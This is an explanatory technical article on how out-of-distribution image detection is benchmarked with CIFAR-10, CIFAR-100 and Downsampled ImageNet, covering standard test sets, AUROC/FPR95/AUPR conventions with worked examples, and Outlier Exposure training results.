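# CIFAR-10, Downsampled ImageNet and the standard test sets for out-of-distribution image detection

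## How out-of-distribution detection is tested and scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. For images, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Pictures from the same source and classes as the training set are in-distribution (ID). Pictures from another source or outside those classes are OOD, and an OOD detector is a rule that flags them.

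Since 2017, researchers have mostly tested out-of-distribution detection by training a classifier on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two sets of very small colour photographs. They then show it images from a fixed list of other sources, such as random noise, textures, house numbers and scenes. Researchers also use Downsampled ImageNet, a low-resolution copy of a much larger photograph collection, as extra training data or as a dataset in its own right.

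### Why a classifier needs a warning signal

A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has no eleventh output for "something else", so a photograph of a teapot still comes out as one of the ten. For each image x the network computes one number per class, the logits z₁ to z₁₀, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

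pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The ten probabilities sum to 1 whatever the image shows. Even for a strange image, they can be far from an even 10% each, because the exponential magnifies differences between logits. If one logit is 2 and the other nine are 0, the top class gets 45%. If that one logit is 5 instead, the top class gets 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

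Such errors give no sign that anything is wrong, so a separate warning is useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a medical model that returns a confident diagnosis when it should pass the patient to a doctor. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) adds the examples of unknown diseases and failing sensors. If a case is flagged, a person can review it or the system can fall back on a more cautious method.

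Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark suite. Roughly, a source of images is OOD if almost everything it produces falls in a region where the ID source produces practically nothing. Their example is a car shown to a classifier of animals. A blurred photograph of a dog stays ID under their scheme, because "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call a change in what the picture shows a semantic shift, and a change only in how it looks a covariate shift. The standard tests are meant to measure how well a method detects semantic shift.

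### The protocol

The usual experiment has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the training images of the ID dataset. For CIFAR-10 that means 50,000 images.
2. Choose a formula that gives any image an anomaly score, a single number that should come out higher for OOD images.
3. Score the ID dataset's test images, which played no part in training, and then score images from a second dataset with different classes.
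4. Compare the two sets of scores, repeat with other OOD datasets, and average.

In use, the detector would also need a threshold λ. It would flag an image as out-of-distribution when the score S(x) is at least λ and otherwise keep the classifier's answer.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets to test it. Earlier studies of anomaly detection for deep classifiers often had poor or proprietary data. Reusing datasets made experiments very easy because an image counts as OOD based on the dataset it came from, so nobody has to label it.

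Their detector is just as simple. It takes the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of whichever class the network ranks highest, and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD image. As an anomaly score:

S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Only the order of the scores matters, so 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x) gives the same results and is easier to read. The method needs no retraining and no OOD images.

Confidence can be a useful score even when a network assigns 91% to noise, because detection only requires confidence to be lower for OOD images than for ID ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of scenes an average confidence of 72%, which is far too high for pictures outside all ten classes. The scenes were still easy to tell apart from the CIFAR-10 test images, because those usually got even higher values.

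Later detectors mostly keep the protocol and change the score. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an early and influential example. ODIN divides the logits by a constant (as large as 1,000) before the softmax and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. The shift tends to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores.

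ODIN also raised a question of fairness in testing. Its constant and the size of its nudge both need tuning, and Liang and colleagues tuned them separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. A deployed system doesn't have examples of the OOD images it will encounter. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues refused to tune on the test sources, and they warned that their results were not directly comparable with ODIN's.

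Zhang and colleagues made the stricter practice a rule. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet (a set of 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels) for tuning, and they exclude those 20 classes from the test. Similarly, when methods such as Outlier Exposure train on extra outlier images, those images may not share classes with the test outliers. They admit that the previous version of their suite broke this rule, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

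### AUROC, with a worked example

Suppose a detector scores five ID images and four OOD images by 1 − MSP. The ID images get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The OOD images get 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. (With ten classes 0.9 is the highest score possible, since the top class can never fall below 10%.) In order, with the OOD images in bold:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, **0.35**, 0.4, **0.5**, 0.6, **0.7**, **0.9**

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images flagged as the threshold drops step by step from the top. Here the first two steps flag half the OOD images and no ID images, and the third wrongly flags the ID image at 0.6.

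The area is easier to interpret as the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID image. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The OOD image at 0.35 scores higher than three ID images, the one at 0.5 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. That puts 17 of the 20 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 85%.

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a scale, which they called debatable, on which 90% and up is excellent, the 80s are good, the 70s fair and the 60s poor. Their MSP detector, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, scored 95% against scene photographs and 97% against Gaussian noise, images in which every pixel value is an independent random draw. With a CIFAR-100 network, it scored 91% and 88%.

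AUROC needs no threshold, and its value is the same whichever group is treated as the "positive" class, the one the detector is looking for. Swapping the groups and flipping the sign of the scores leaves the same 17 pairs in the right order.

### Two meanings of FPR95

A detector can have a high AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, and still perform badly at the threshold used in practice. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the plain MSP detector on one CIFAR-100 network reached an AUROC of 84.3% against Gaussian noise. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the ID images, the same detector also accepted 99.2% of the noise images. The noise images got lower confidence than most ID images, but almost none fell below the threshold, which excluded only the least confident 5% of ID images.

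Papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. This is the share of the negative group that the detector gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95% of the positive group right. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which group is treated as positive, and papers differ on that choice.

The nine scores above show the difference. The sample is so small that it is simpler to demand 100% in place of 95%.

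- Take OOD as positive. To catch all four OOD images, the threshold must come down to 0.35. That also flags the ID images at 0.4 and 0.6, so there are false alarms on 2 of 5, a rate of 40%.
- Take ID as positive. To keep all five ID images, the threshold must sit just above 0.6. That lets through the OOD images at 0.35 and 0.5, which is 2 of 4, a rate of 50%.

Both are "the false positive rate", from the same detector on the same images. The first counts false alarms and the second counts misses.

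Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the first convention, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD. ODIN, published a year earlier by Liang and colleagues, uses the second, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images missed. For the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure reports an FPR95 of 34.9%, averaged over its OOD test sets, and ODIN reports 34.7% for one of its networks against crops from Tiny ImageNet. These figures measure different errors, so their similarity does not show that the baseline result was reproduced.

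Later work often uses the second convention, but it never became standard. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the metric as the proportion of OOD images mistaken for ID. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, counts ID images as positive, but version 1.5, released a year later, counts OOD images as positive. The `pytorch_ood.utils.metrics` module in pytorch-ood, a software library for these experiments, also counts OOD images as positive.

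Some papers mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, defines OOD images as positive but describes FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID images are classified correctly. Under that description, the rate would always be 5%, because the false positives would be the other 5% of ID images. Presumably the benchmark reports the share of OOD images missed. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses, and the text may not be enough to determine it.

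### AUPR and the mix of images

The third common metric is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls.

AUPR depends on the mix of ID and OOD images because precision depends on how many ID images could cause false alarms. In the worked example, the area can be approximated by averaging the precision each time the falling threshold reaches another OOD image. The values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 85%. Adding three copies of each ID image gives 20 ID images and still four OOD images. With the same detector, the AUROC stays at 85%, since 68 of 80 pairs are in the right order. But the precisions become 1/1, 2/2, 3/7 and 4/12, and the AUPR drops to 69%.

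The chance level also changes, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, which falls from 44% to 17% in the example. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level next to every AUPR. They also report the metric twice, once with each group as positive. For CIFAR-10 against scene photographs, they report 89% with ID as positive, where chance is 33%, and 97% with OOD as positive, where chance is 67%.

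Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD image for every five ID images in all their experiments because they considered AUPR most useful when anomalies are infrequent. Their MSP baseline for CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 89.3% and an AUPR of 59.2%, compared with an AUPR of 97% in the earlier paper. The networks and test images differ, but most of the gap comes from the ratio. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without its ratio, and of the three metrics only AUROC stays the same when both the ratio and the convention change.

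### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The two CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University assembled by running web image searches for English nouns and shrinking the results to 32×32 pixels. Each image's only label was its search term, which was unreliable. For the CIFAR datasets, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reports that students were paid to go through the results for chosen classes and remove the wrong ones. A picture had to be photo-realistic and show one prominent example of the object, and the class name had to be a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?" Krizhevsky and his colleagues then checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates.

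CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 6,000 in each of its ten classes, divided into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training and test images, but 100 classes of 600 images each. Krizhevsky's page for the datasets lists these classes in 20 groups of five. The reptiles, for instance, are crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle. CIFAR-100 is much harder to classify because it has fewer examples per class and the classes within a group are similar. Liang and colleagues' networks misclassified about 4 to 5% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 20 to 22% of those in CIFAR-100.

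CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common. For example, CIFAR-10's truck and automobile classes exclude pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky pointed out in 2009 that CIFAR-100 could therefore supply negative examples for CIFAR-10, and OOD researchers later used it in nearly the same way.

These small images became the usual testbed mainly because they take little storage and computing time. A 32×32 colour image is 3,072 numbers, and the whole of CIFAR-10 is a download of about 160 megabytes. ImageNet, the standard large collection, takes up 145 gigabytes, and its images have roughly 50 times as many pixels at the usual working size. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, estimate that training a strong ImageNet model takes several months on one graphics processor, and they made their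 smaller version of ImageNet to shorten that time. On CIFAR-10, Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, gives about five minutes for a standard network and 3.29 seconds for his own method to reach 94% accuracy, which matches one estimate of human performance on the dataset.

Fast training is especially useful here because two networks with the same design and data still differ a little by chance, so a small gain from a new detector can be luck. Hendrycks and colleagues average their image results over ten runs, which takes an afternoon on CIFAR-10 but a large amount of compute on ImageNet. Researchers also keep using the same datasets out of habit. Jordan estimates that thousands of research projects use CIFAR-10 each year, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) still scores CIFAR-100 networks against the six OOD datasets that Zhang and colleagues listed in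 2023. In one of its comparisons, the MSP baseline has an average AUROC of 79.4% across the six.

A network built for 32×32 images needs OOD images of the same size. Most other collections have larger images, so researchers have to crop or shrink them. Liang and colleagues did both to Tiny ImageNet. The same CIFAR-10 network and MSP detector wrongly accepted 34.7% of the cropped images and 40.8% of the shrunken ones as in-distribution.

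## What the standard test sets contain

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR networks on only two kinds of outlier, scene photographs and Gaussian noise. Later researchers added more, and by the end of 2018 they might test a CIFAR-10 detector on seven or eight sets. Most of the sets in use now go back to a few papers from those years.

### The baseline paper and ODIN

The scenes came from SUN (Scene UNderstanding), a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of place. They differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in content, since each shows a whole place instead of one prominent object, while the noise images depict nothing.

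Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their classifier of handwritten digits on a wider range of outliers: handwritten characters (Omniglot), letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The handwritten characters look most like the training data, but the baseline detected them better than the printed letters, with an AUROC of 96% against 85%.

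For ODIN, Liang and colleagues used seven test sets, all at 32×32 pixels:

- **Tiny ImageNet (crop):** a random 32×32 patch from each of the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet.
- **Tiny ImageNet (resize):** the same 10,000 images, each shrunk whole to 32×32.
- **LSUN (crop) and LSUN (resize):** the same two treatments of 10,000 test images from LSUN, a collection of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, churches and kitchens.
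- **iSUN:** 8,925 photographs from SUN, shrunk to 32×32.
- **Gaussian noise:** 10,000 images in which every red, green and blue value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
- **Uniform noise:** 10,000 images in which every value is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

With a variance of 1, about 31% of the Gaussian draws fall below 0 and another 31% land above 1, so clipping sets more than 60% of the final values to exactly 0 or 1. The resulting images are mostly saturated colour, while uniform noise has all brightness levels in equal measure.

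Cropping and shrinking also produce quite different tests from the same photographs. A 32×32 crop covers a quarter of a 64×64 image and may show only a dog's fur, whereas a shrunken image keeps the whole layout. Liang and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between image collections, and found that the cropped sets tend to be further from CIFAR-100 than the shrunken ones. They suggest this is because a crop has only local context.

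Whether the images are cropped or shrunk can have a large effect on detection. With one network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN missed 17.3% of the cropped Tiny ImageNet images and 44.3% of the shrunken ones, with the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images. Crops can also be harder to detect. With the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 8.7% of the LSUN crops and 3.8% of the shrunken LSUN images.

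### The Outlier Exposure suite

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their CIFAR networks on eight sets: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise, blobs, Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN and the CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on. By their count, this was about twice as many as in most earlier work.

In Rademacher noise, each of the 3,072 values in an image is −1 or 1 with equal probability. On the usual pixel scale that means 0 or 255, so every pixel is one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Gaussian noise also contains intermediate shades. In both kinds of noise, a pixel's value is independent of its neighbours' values, very unlike in a photograph.

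Blobs are different in this respect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them only as generated, amorphous shapes with definite edges, which isn't enough to rebuild them. The software library detectors has working code, with a reference to the Outlier Exposure repository:

1. Fill the image with random 0s and 1s, where each value has a 70% chance of being 1. The three colour channels are independent.
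2. Blur each channel with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. This turns the dots into smooth patches whose values average about 0.7.
3. Set every value below 0.75 to 0.
4. Multiply by 255 and round down.

The third step creates the edges, because the values that remain are at least 191 out of 255 and sit right next to areas of 0. It keeps only the patches that came out slightly brighter than average, roughly a quarter of each channel, and these overlap in different colours. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to match, as they do in photographs, but the shapes depict nothing. The library makes 224×224 images by default, so a CIFAR test needs the size changed to 32×32.

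The same library generates Gaussian noise by ODIN's recipe. Hendrycks and colleagues specify independent Gaussian values but not their variance, so a reader can't be sure of reproducing their noise from the description alone.

The other five sets are photographs:

- **Textures** has 5,640 pictures of surfaces and patterns in 47 categories. They have natural colours and fine detail but usually no single object to recognise.
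- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) has photographs of house numbers, cropped to 32×32 around a digit. There are ten classes, 0 to 9, and 26,032 test images. The content is new to a CIFAR network, and the pictures are much more alike than those in CIFAR-10.
- **Places365** has scenes from 365 categories, with 1.8 million photographs in its training part.
- **LSUN** also has scenes, but from fewer categories.
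- **The other CIFAR dataset** has new classes of object in pictures from the same original collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the list when they trained on datasets other than CIFAR. For a network trained on SVHN, they added icons and photographed characters as outliers. They removed number icons, digits, and letters that could be mistaken for digits, such as "O" and "l".

### Six natural-image sets, then OpenOOD

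After 2020, many CIFAR papers left out the synthetic images and used six sets of photographs: Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN (crop), LSUN (resize) and iSUN. The first three were in the Outlier Exposure suite, and the other three came from ODIN. Four of the six show scenes, so an average over all six mostly measures how well a detector separates scenes from objects. A collection of everyday objects like CIFAR would be a harder test, but none of the six is one.

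Practice was still far from uniform. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of datasets. OpenOOD was an attempt to fix one list and to separate the hard tests from the easy ones. For CIFAR-10, version 1.5 has two groups:

- **Near-OOD:** CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does.
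- **Far-OOD:** MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365, which differ in both content and low-level image statistics.

For a CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near group. The list has six sets either way, but it shares only SVHN, Textures and Places365 with the six natural-image sets above. "The six standard OOD datasets" can therefore mean either this list or the earlier one.

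Whether a set is near or far depends on the training data. The first version of *OpenOOD* put CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in the far group for networks trained on MNIST. It defined near-OOD as a semantic shift alone and far-OOD as a semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. By this definition, CIFAR-100 is the clearest near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, because the two share a source and differ only in their classes, while Tiny ImageNet also comes from a different source.

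The two versions also have different far groups for CIFAR. The 2022 version includes Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, where version 1.5 has SVHN, so their far-OOD averages are not comparable. Both versions leave out 1,305 Places365 images and about 1,200 Tiny ImageNet images (1,207 in the first description and 1,203 in the second) because they show CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues also rejected ODIN's shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect.

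The table shows which suite has which sets for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Test set | Main difference from CIFAR-10 | Hendrycks and Gimpel | ODIN | Outlier Exposure | Six natural-image sets | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Unrelated neighbouring pixels | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Uniform noise | Unrelated pixels, all brightness levels equally common | | yes | tuning only | | |
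| Rademacher noise | Unrelated pixels, extreme values only | | | yes | | |
| Blobs | Smooth shapes that depict nothing | | | yes | | |
| Textures | Surfaces without a main object | | | yes | yes | yes |
| SVHN | Photographed digits | | | yes | yes | yes |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits without colour | | | | | yes |
| SUN or iSUN | Scenes | SUN | iSUN | | iSUN | |
| LSUN | Scenes | | crop, resize | yes | crop, resize | |
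| Places365 | Scenes | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Tiny ImageNet | New objects from another source | | crop, resize | | | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | New objects from the same source | | | yes | | yes |

### Validation anomalies and the objection to tuning on test outliers

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each test set, trying ten values of the constant that divides the logits and 21 sizes of pixel shift. They kept whichever of the 210 combinations wrongly accepted the fewest held-out images. ODIN's seven results for a network may therefore come from seven different settings, one tuned to each test set.

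In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) reused ODIN's sets and also pooled the five photographic ones into a single test of 48,925 images, so one threshold had to work for all five, as it would in real use.

One objection to tuning on outliers is that a deployed system has no examples of them. Liang and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that the choice of outliers for tuning appears to be unimportant, which would mean that settings chosen on one set also work on others. Zhang and colleagues, however, list tuning on test outliers among the field's erroneous practices and warn that it leads to overoptimistic results. When they tuned ODIN on separate validation images, it scored 82.9% AUROC on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, below the 88.0% of plain MSP. ODIN's large advantage clearly did not carry over, though the tuning may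 not account for all of the drop, because their network and test sets were also different.

Hendrycks and colleagues got around the problem by making their own outliers for tuning. Apart from uniform noise, all of them are altered ID images, so no second dataset is necessary:

- **Uniform noise:** every value drawn evenly from the classifier's input range.
- **Arithmetic mean:** the pixel-by-pixel average of two random images, which looks like a double exposure.
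- **Geometric mean:** the square root of the product of two images' pixel values. A pixel comes out dark if it is very dark in either image.
- **Jigsaw:** one image cut into 16 equal patches and shuffled. For a CIFAR image, each patch is 8×8 pixels.
- **Speckle noise:** an image with random grain.
- **RGB ghosting:** an image with its colour channels shifted and reordered.
- **Inversion:** an image with some or all of its colour channels inverted, as in a photographic negative.

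They used these images early on to choose how much weight to give the outliers in training (0.5 for all image experiments) and kept that value for every test set.

This procedure is much fairer than ODIN's, but it has two weaknesses. Uniform noise resembles the Gaussian noise in the test suite, so that test isn't entirely new to the method. Also, a speckled or inverted picture of a dog still shows a dog, so tuning on such pictures partly favors detectors that react to covariate shift.

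DeVries and Taylor proposed choosing the threshold with another substitute for outliers, the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Using these images requires no extra data collection.

Training images need similar care. On their *outlier exposure* code page, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) offer 300,000 web images as a replacement for the full 80 Million Tiny Images. They removed images that belong to CIFAR classes. They also removed images that belong to Places or LSUN classes, so a network doesn't train on the kinds of scene it will later have to detect.

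### Three small versions of ImageNet

Researchers use three reduced versions of ImageNet, and the names are easy to confuse.

In this field, "Downsampled ImageNet" usually means the version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues released in 2017. It keeps all 1,000 classes and every image, changing only the resolution. Each class has 732 to 1,300 training images and another 50 for validation. The three copies are officially named ImageNet16x16, ImageNet32x32 and ImageNet64x64, after their dimensions in pixels, and take up 1, 4 and 16 gigabytes respectively.

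Aaron van den Oord and colleagues made the first dataset called Downsampled ImageNet in 2016 for *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper about generative models, which learn to produce images. It also contains all the ImageNet images, but it has no labels because their models didn't need any, so nobody can train a classifier on it as it stands.

Tiny ImageNet has only 200 of the classes, with 500 training images in each, at 64×64 pixels. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, its makers used bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where the object is, to crop each picture so that it contains the object. Downsampled ImageNet has no such crop. If a dog in a field takes up a quarter of a photograph's width, it is eight pixels wide in the 32×32 version of Downsampled ImageNet, and the rest of the picture is mostly grass. In Tiny ImageNet, the dog would fill much more of the frame, as objects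 do in CIFAR-10.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues offered their dataset as an alternative to CIFAR because CIFAR-10 was becoming too easy. The best error rate on it was about 3%, well below the human estimate. Full-size ImageNet took too much computation for most experiments. Shrinking the images reduces the computation and also makes them harder to classify, because a 32×32 picture has much less detail.

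Downsampled ImageNet is easy to use in place of CIFAR because its files have the same format, and its 32×32 images can train networks designed for CIFAR without changes to the architecture. The paper introducing it compares six resizing methods by training a small network on the output of each. Five gave very similar results, and nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels and discards the rest, did worst. The dataset uses the box method, which averages the block of original pixels behind each new one. It also squeezes every photograph into a square, which distorts its proportions.

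The largest network tested on the 32×32 version of Downsampled ImageNet took almost 14 days to train on one graphics processor and still misclassified 41.0% of the validation images, which left plenty of room for improvement. Its error rate roughly matched the 40.7% of AlexNet, the pioneering 2012 network trained on full-size images. The best learning rates were much the same at all three resolutions, which suggested that researchers could tune settings on small images and use them on larger ones.

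None of this work was about OOD detection, but OOD researchers have since used Downsampled ImageNet in three ways. They pre-train networks on it before training them on CIFAR, draw auxiliary outliers from it, or use it as either the ID or the OOD dataset in a test.

Downsampled ImageNet's 1,000 classes include all 200 of Tiny ImageNet's, so a network that trains on the full set as outliers has already seen the classes in one of OpenOOD's near-OOD tests. The 1,000 classes also include many kinds of dog, bird and truck, which are ID for CIFAR-10.

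Zhang and colleagues built a training set that avoids both problems. They started with the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, then used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. They named the set TIN-597 after the 597 remaining classes, none of which are in Tiny ImageNet despite the name.

### Which suites are still in use

Papers from 2026 still use both the older list and OpenOOD's. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test a CIFAR-10 network on Textures, Places365, iSUN, LSUN (crop) and LSUN (resize), and call this choice typical. This is the list of six natural-image sets with SVHN removed, so four of the five sets show scenes. It also keeps the shrunken LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues rejected three years earlier. Shen and colleagues use the validation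 anomalies from Outlier Exposure to study the effect of their method's settings.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenOOD's near and far groups for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* does the same for CIFAR-100. The three papers show that the field has not settled on one suite, but they are too few to show which is more common. None of the three includes random noise or blobs in its test sets.

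The two traditions also use Tiny ImageNet in incompatible ways. Shen and colleagues train on it as a source of outliers, while Park and colleagues include it in their near-OOD test group. Testing Shen and colleagues' detector on that group would therefore be unfair.

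## Training experiments with Downsampled ImageNet and other extra images

Researchers who build a detector from ID data alone have to guess how the network will respond to unfamiliar images. Extra images can reduce this guesswork. Researchers either train the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, or pre-train it on a large labelled dataset before it learns the CIFAR classes. Both approaches raise average scores on the standard suites, but the gains vary a lot between test sets and depend heavily on the choice of extra images.

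### How Outlier Exposure trains a classifier

Outlier Exposure adds one term to the usual training loss. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to class c for image x, and let k be the number of classes. The network then minimises:

(average over ID images of −log f_y(x)) + λ × (average over outliers of H(U; f(x)))

Here y is the correct class, λ is a weight, and H(U; f(x)) is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

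H(U; f(x)) = −(1/k) × (log f₁(x) + log f₂(x) + … + log f_k(x))

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second part is smallest when all k classes get the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. If the network gives an outlier a probability of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine, the second part rises to 4.15, so training discourages such confident answers on outliers. The detector is still MSP, applied to the network trained this way.

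Hendrycks and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 40-2, a 40-layer image classifier with twice the standard number of channels per layer. They trained it on CIFAR for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then trained a copy for ten more epochs on both CIFAR images and outliers, with λ = 0.5. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding all images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The ten epochs used about 1% of that collection, and a fixed set of 50,000 outliers worked nearly as well.

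The extra training barely affected classification, with the error rate on CIFAR-10 going from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but gave a lower classification error of 4.26% and a lower mean FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.50% for the fine-tuned copy.

### Results on each test set

The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning, in percent. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged.

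| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 | CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 | CIFAR-100 network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 12.1 | 64.7 → 95.7 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6 → 0.5 | 39.0 → 17.1 | 79.4 → 93.0 |
| Blobs | 16.2 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 12.1 | 75.3 → 97.2 |
| Textures | 42.8 → 12.2 | 71.5 → 54.4 | 73.8 → 84.8 |
| SVHN | 28.8 → 4.8 | 69.3 → 42.9 | 71.4 → 86.9 |
| Places365 | 47.5 → 17.3 | 70.4 → 49.8 | 74.2 → 86.5 |
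| LSUN | 38.7 → 12.1 | 74.0 → 57.5 | 70.7 → 83.4 |
| The other CIFAR set | 43.5 → 28.0 | 64.9 → 62.1 | 75.4 → 75.7 |
| Mean | 34.9 → 9.5 | 62.7 → 38.5 | 73.1 → 87.9 |

The CIFAR-10 network improved on every test set, including noise and blobs, although its training outliers were photographs. This is good evidence that the method generalises beyond the outliers used in training. The network's weakest result was on CIFAR-100, where it still wrongly flagged 28% of in-distribution images.

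In the equivalent test for the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose by only 0.3 points, while the average over all eight sets rose by almost 15. AUPR on that test fell slightly, from 34.3% to 32.6%.

A scene classifier gave a similar result. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on Places365, exposed it to outliers from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, and tested it on Places69, which has 69 other scene categories. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 61.5% to 63.1% and left FPR95 at about 87%. In both cases, the OOD images resemble the ID images except in their classes.

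The CIFAR-10 network did improve against CIFAR-100, though, from an AUROC of 87.9% to 93.3%. A network trained on Tiny ImageNet also improved, from 72.8% to 97.9%, against the 800 classes of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet that Tiny ImageNet leaves out. Its training outliers came from other classes in the full ImageNet collection, so they were very similar to the test images.

Outlier Exposure improves detection with different networks, though the size of the gain varies. With an All Convolutional Network, an older and simpler design, it reduced mean FPR95 from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100. The method also improves detectors other than MSP. When Hendrycks and colleagues added it to DeVries and Taylor's detector, which has a separate output for confidence, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.7% to 20.8%. They also applied it to density models, which estimate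 how probable an image is.

### Which outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried making outliers by adding noise to ID images. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. They also compared real outliers with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce pictures. An earlier method uses a GAN to generate outliers close to the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3% with plain MSP, 37.3% with GAN images, and 11.8% after they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers.

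The variety of outlier images seems to matter more than their quantity. With outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, a CIFAR-10 network reached a mean AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised that to 85.1%, and fifty to 85.3%. A CIFAR-100 network hardly benefited from outliers drawn from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, used outliers from ImageNet to test the effects of the number of images and the number of classes separately. Detection on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable when they reduced the number of images but kept all 1,000 classes, while every method they tested got worse when they reduced the number of classes but kept the number of images fixed.

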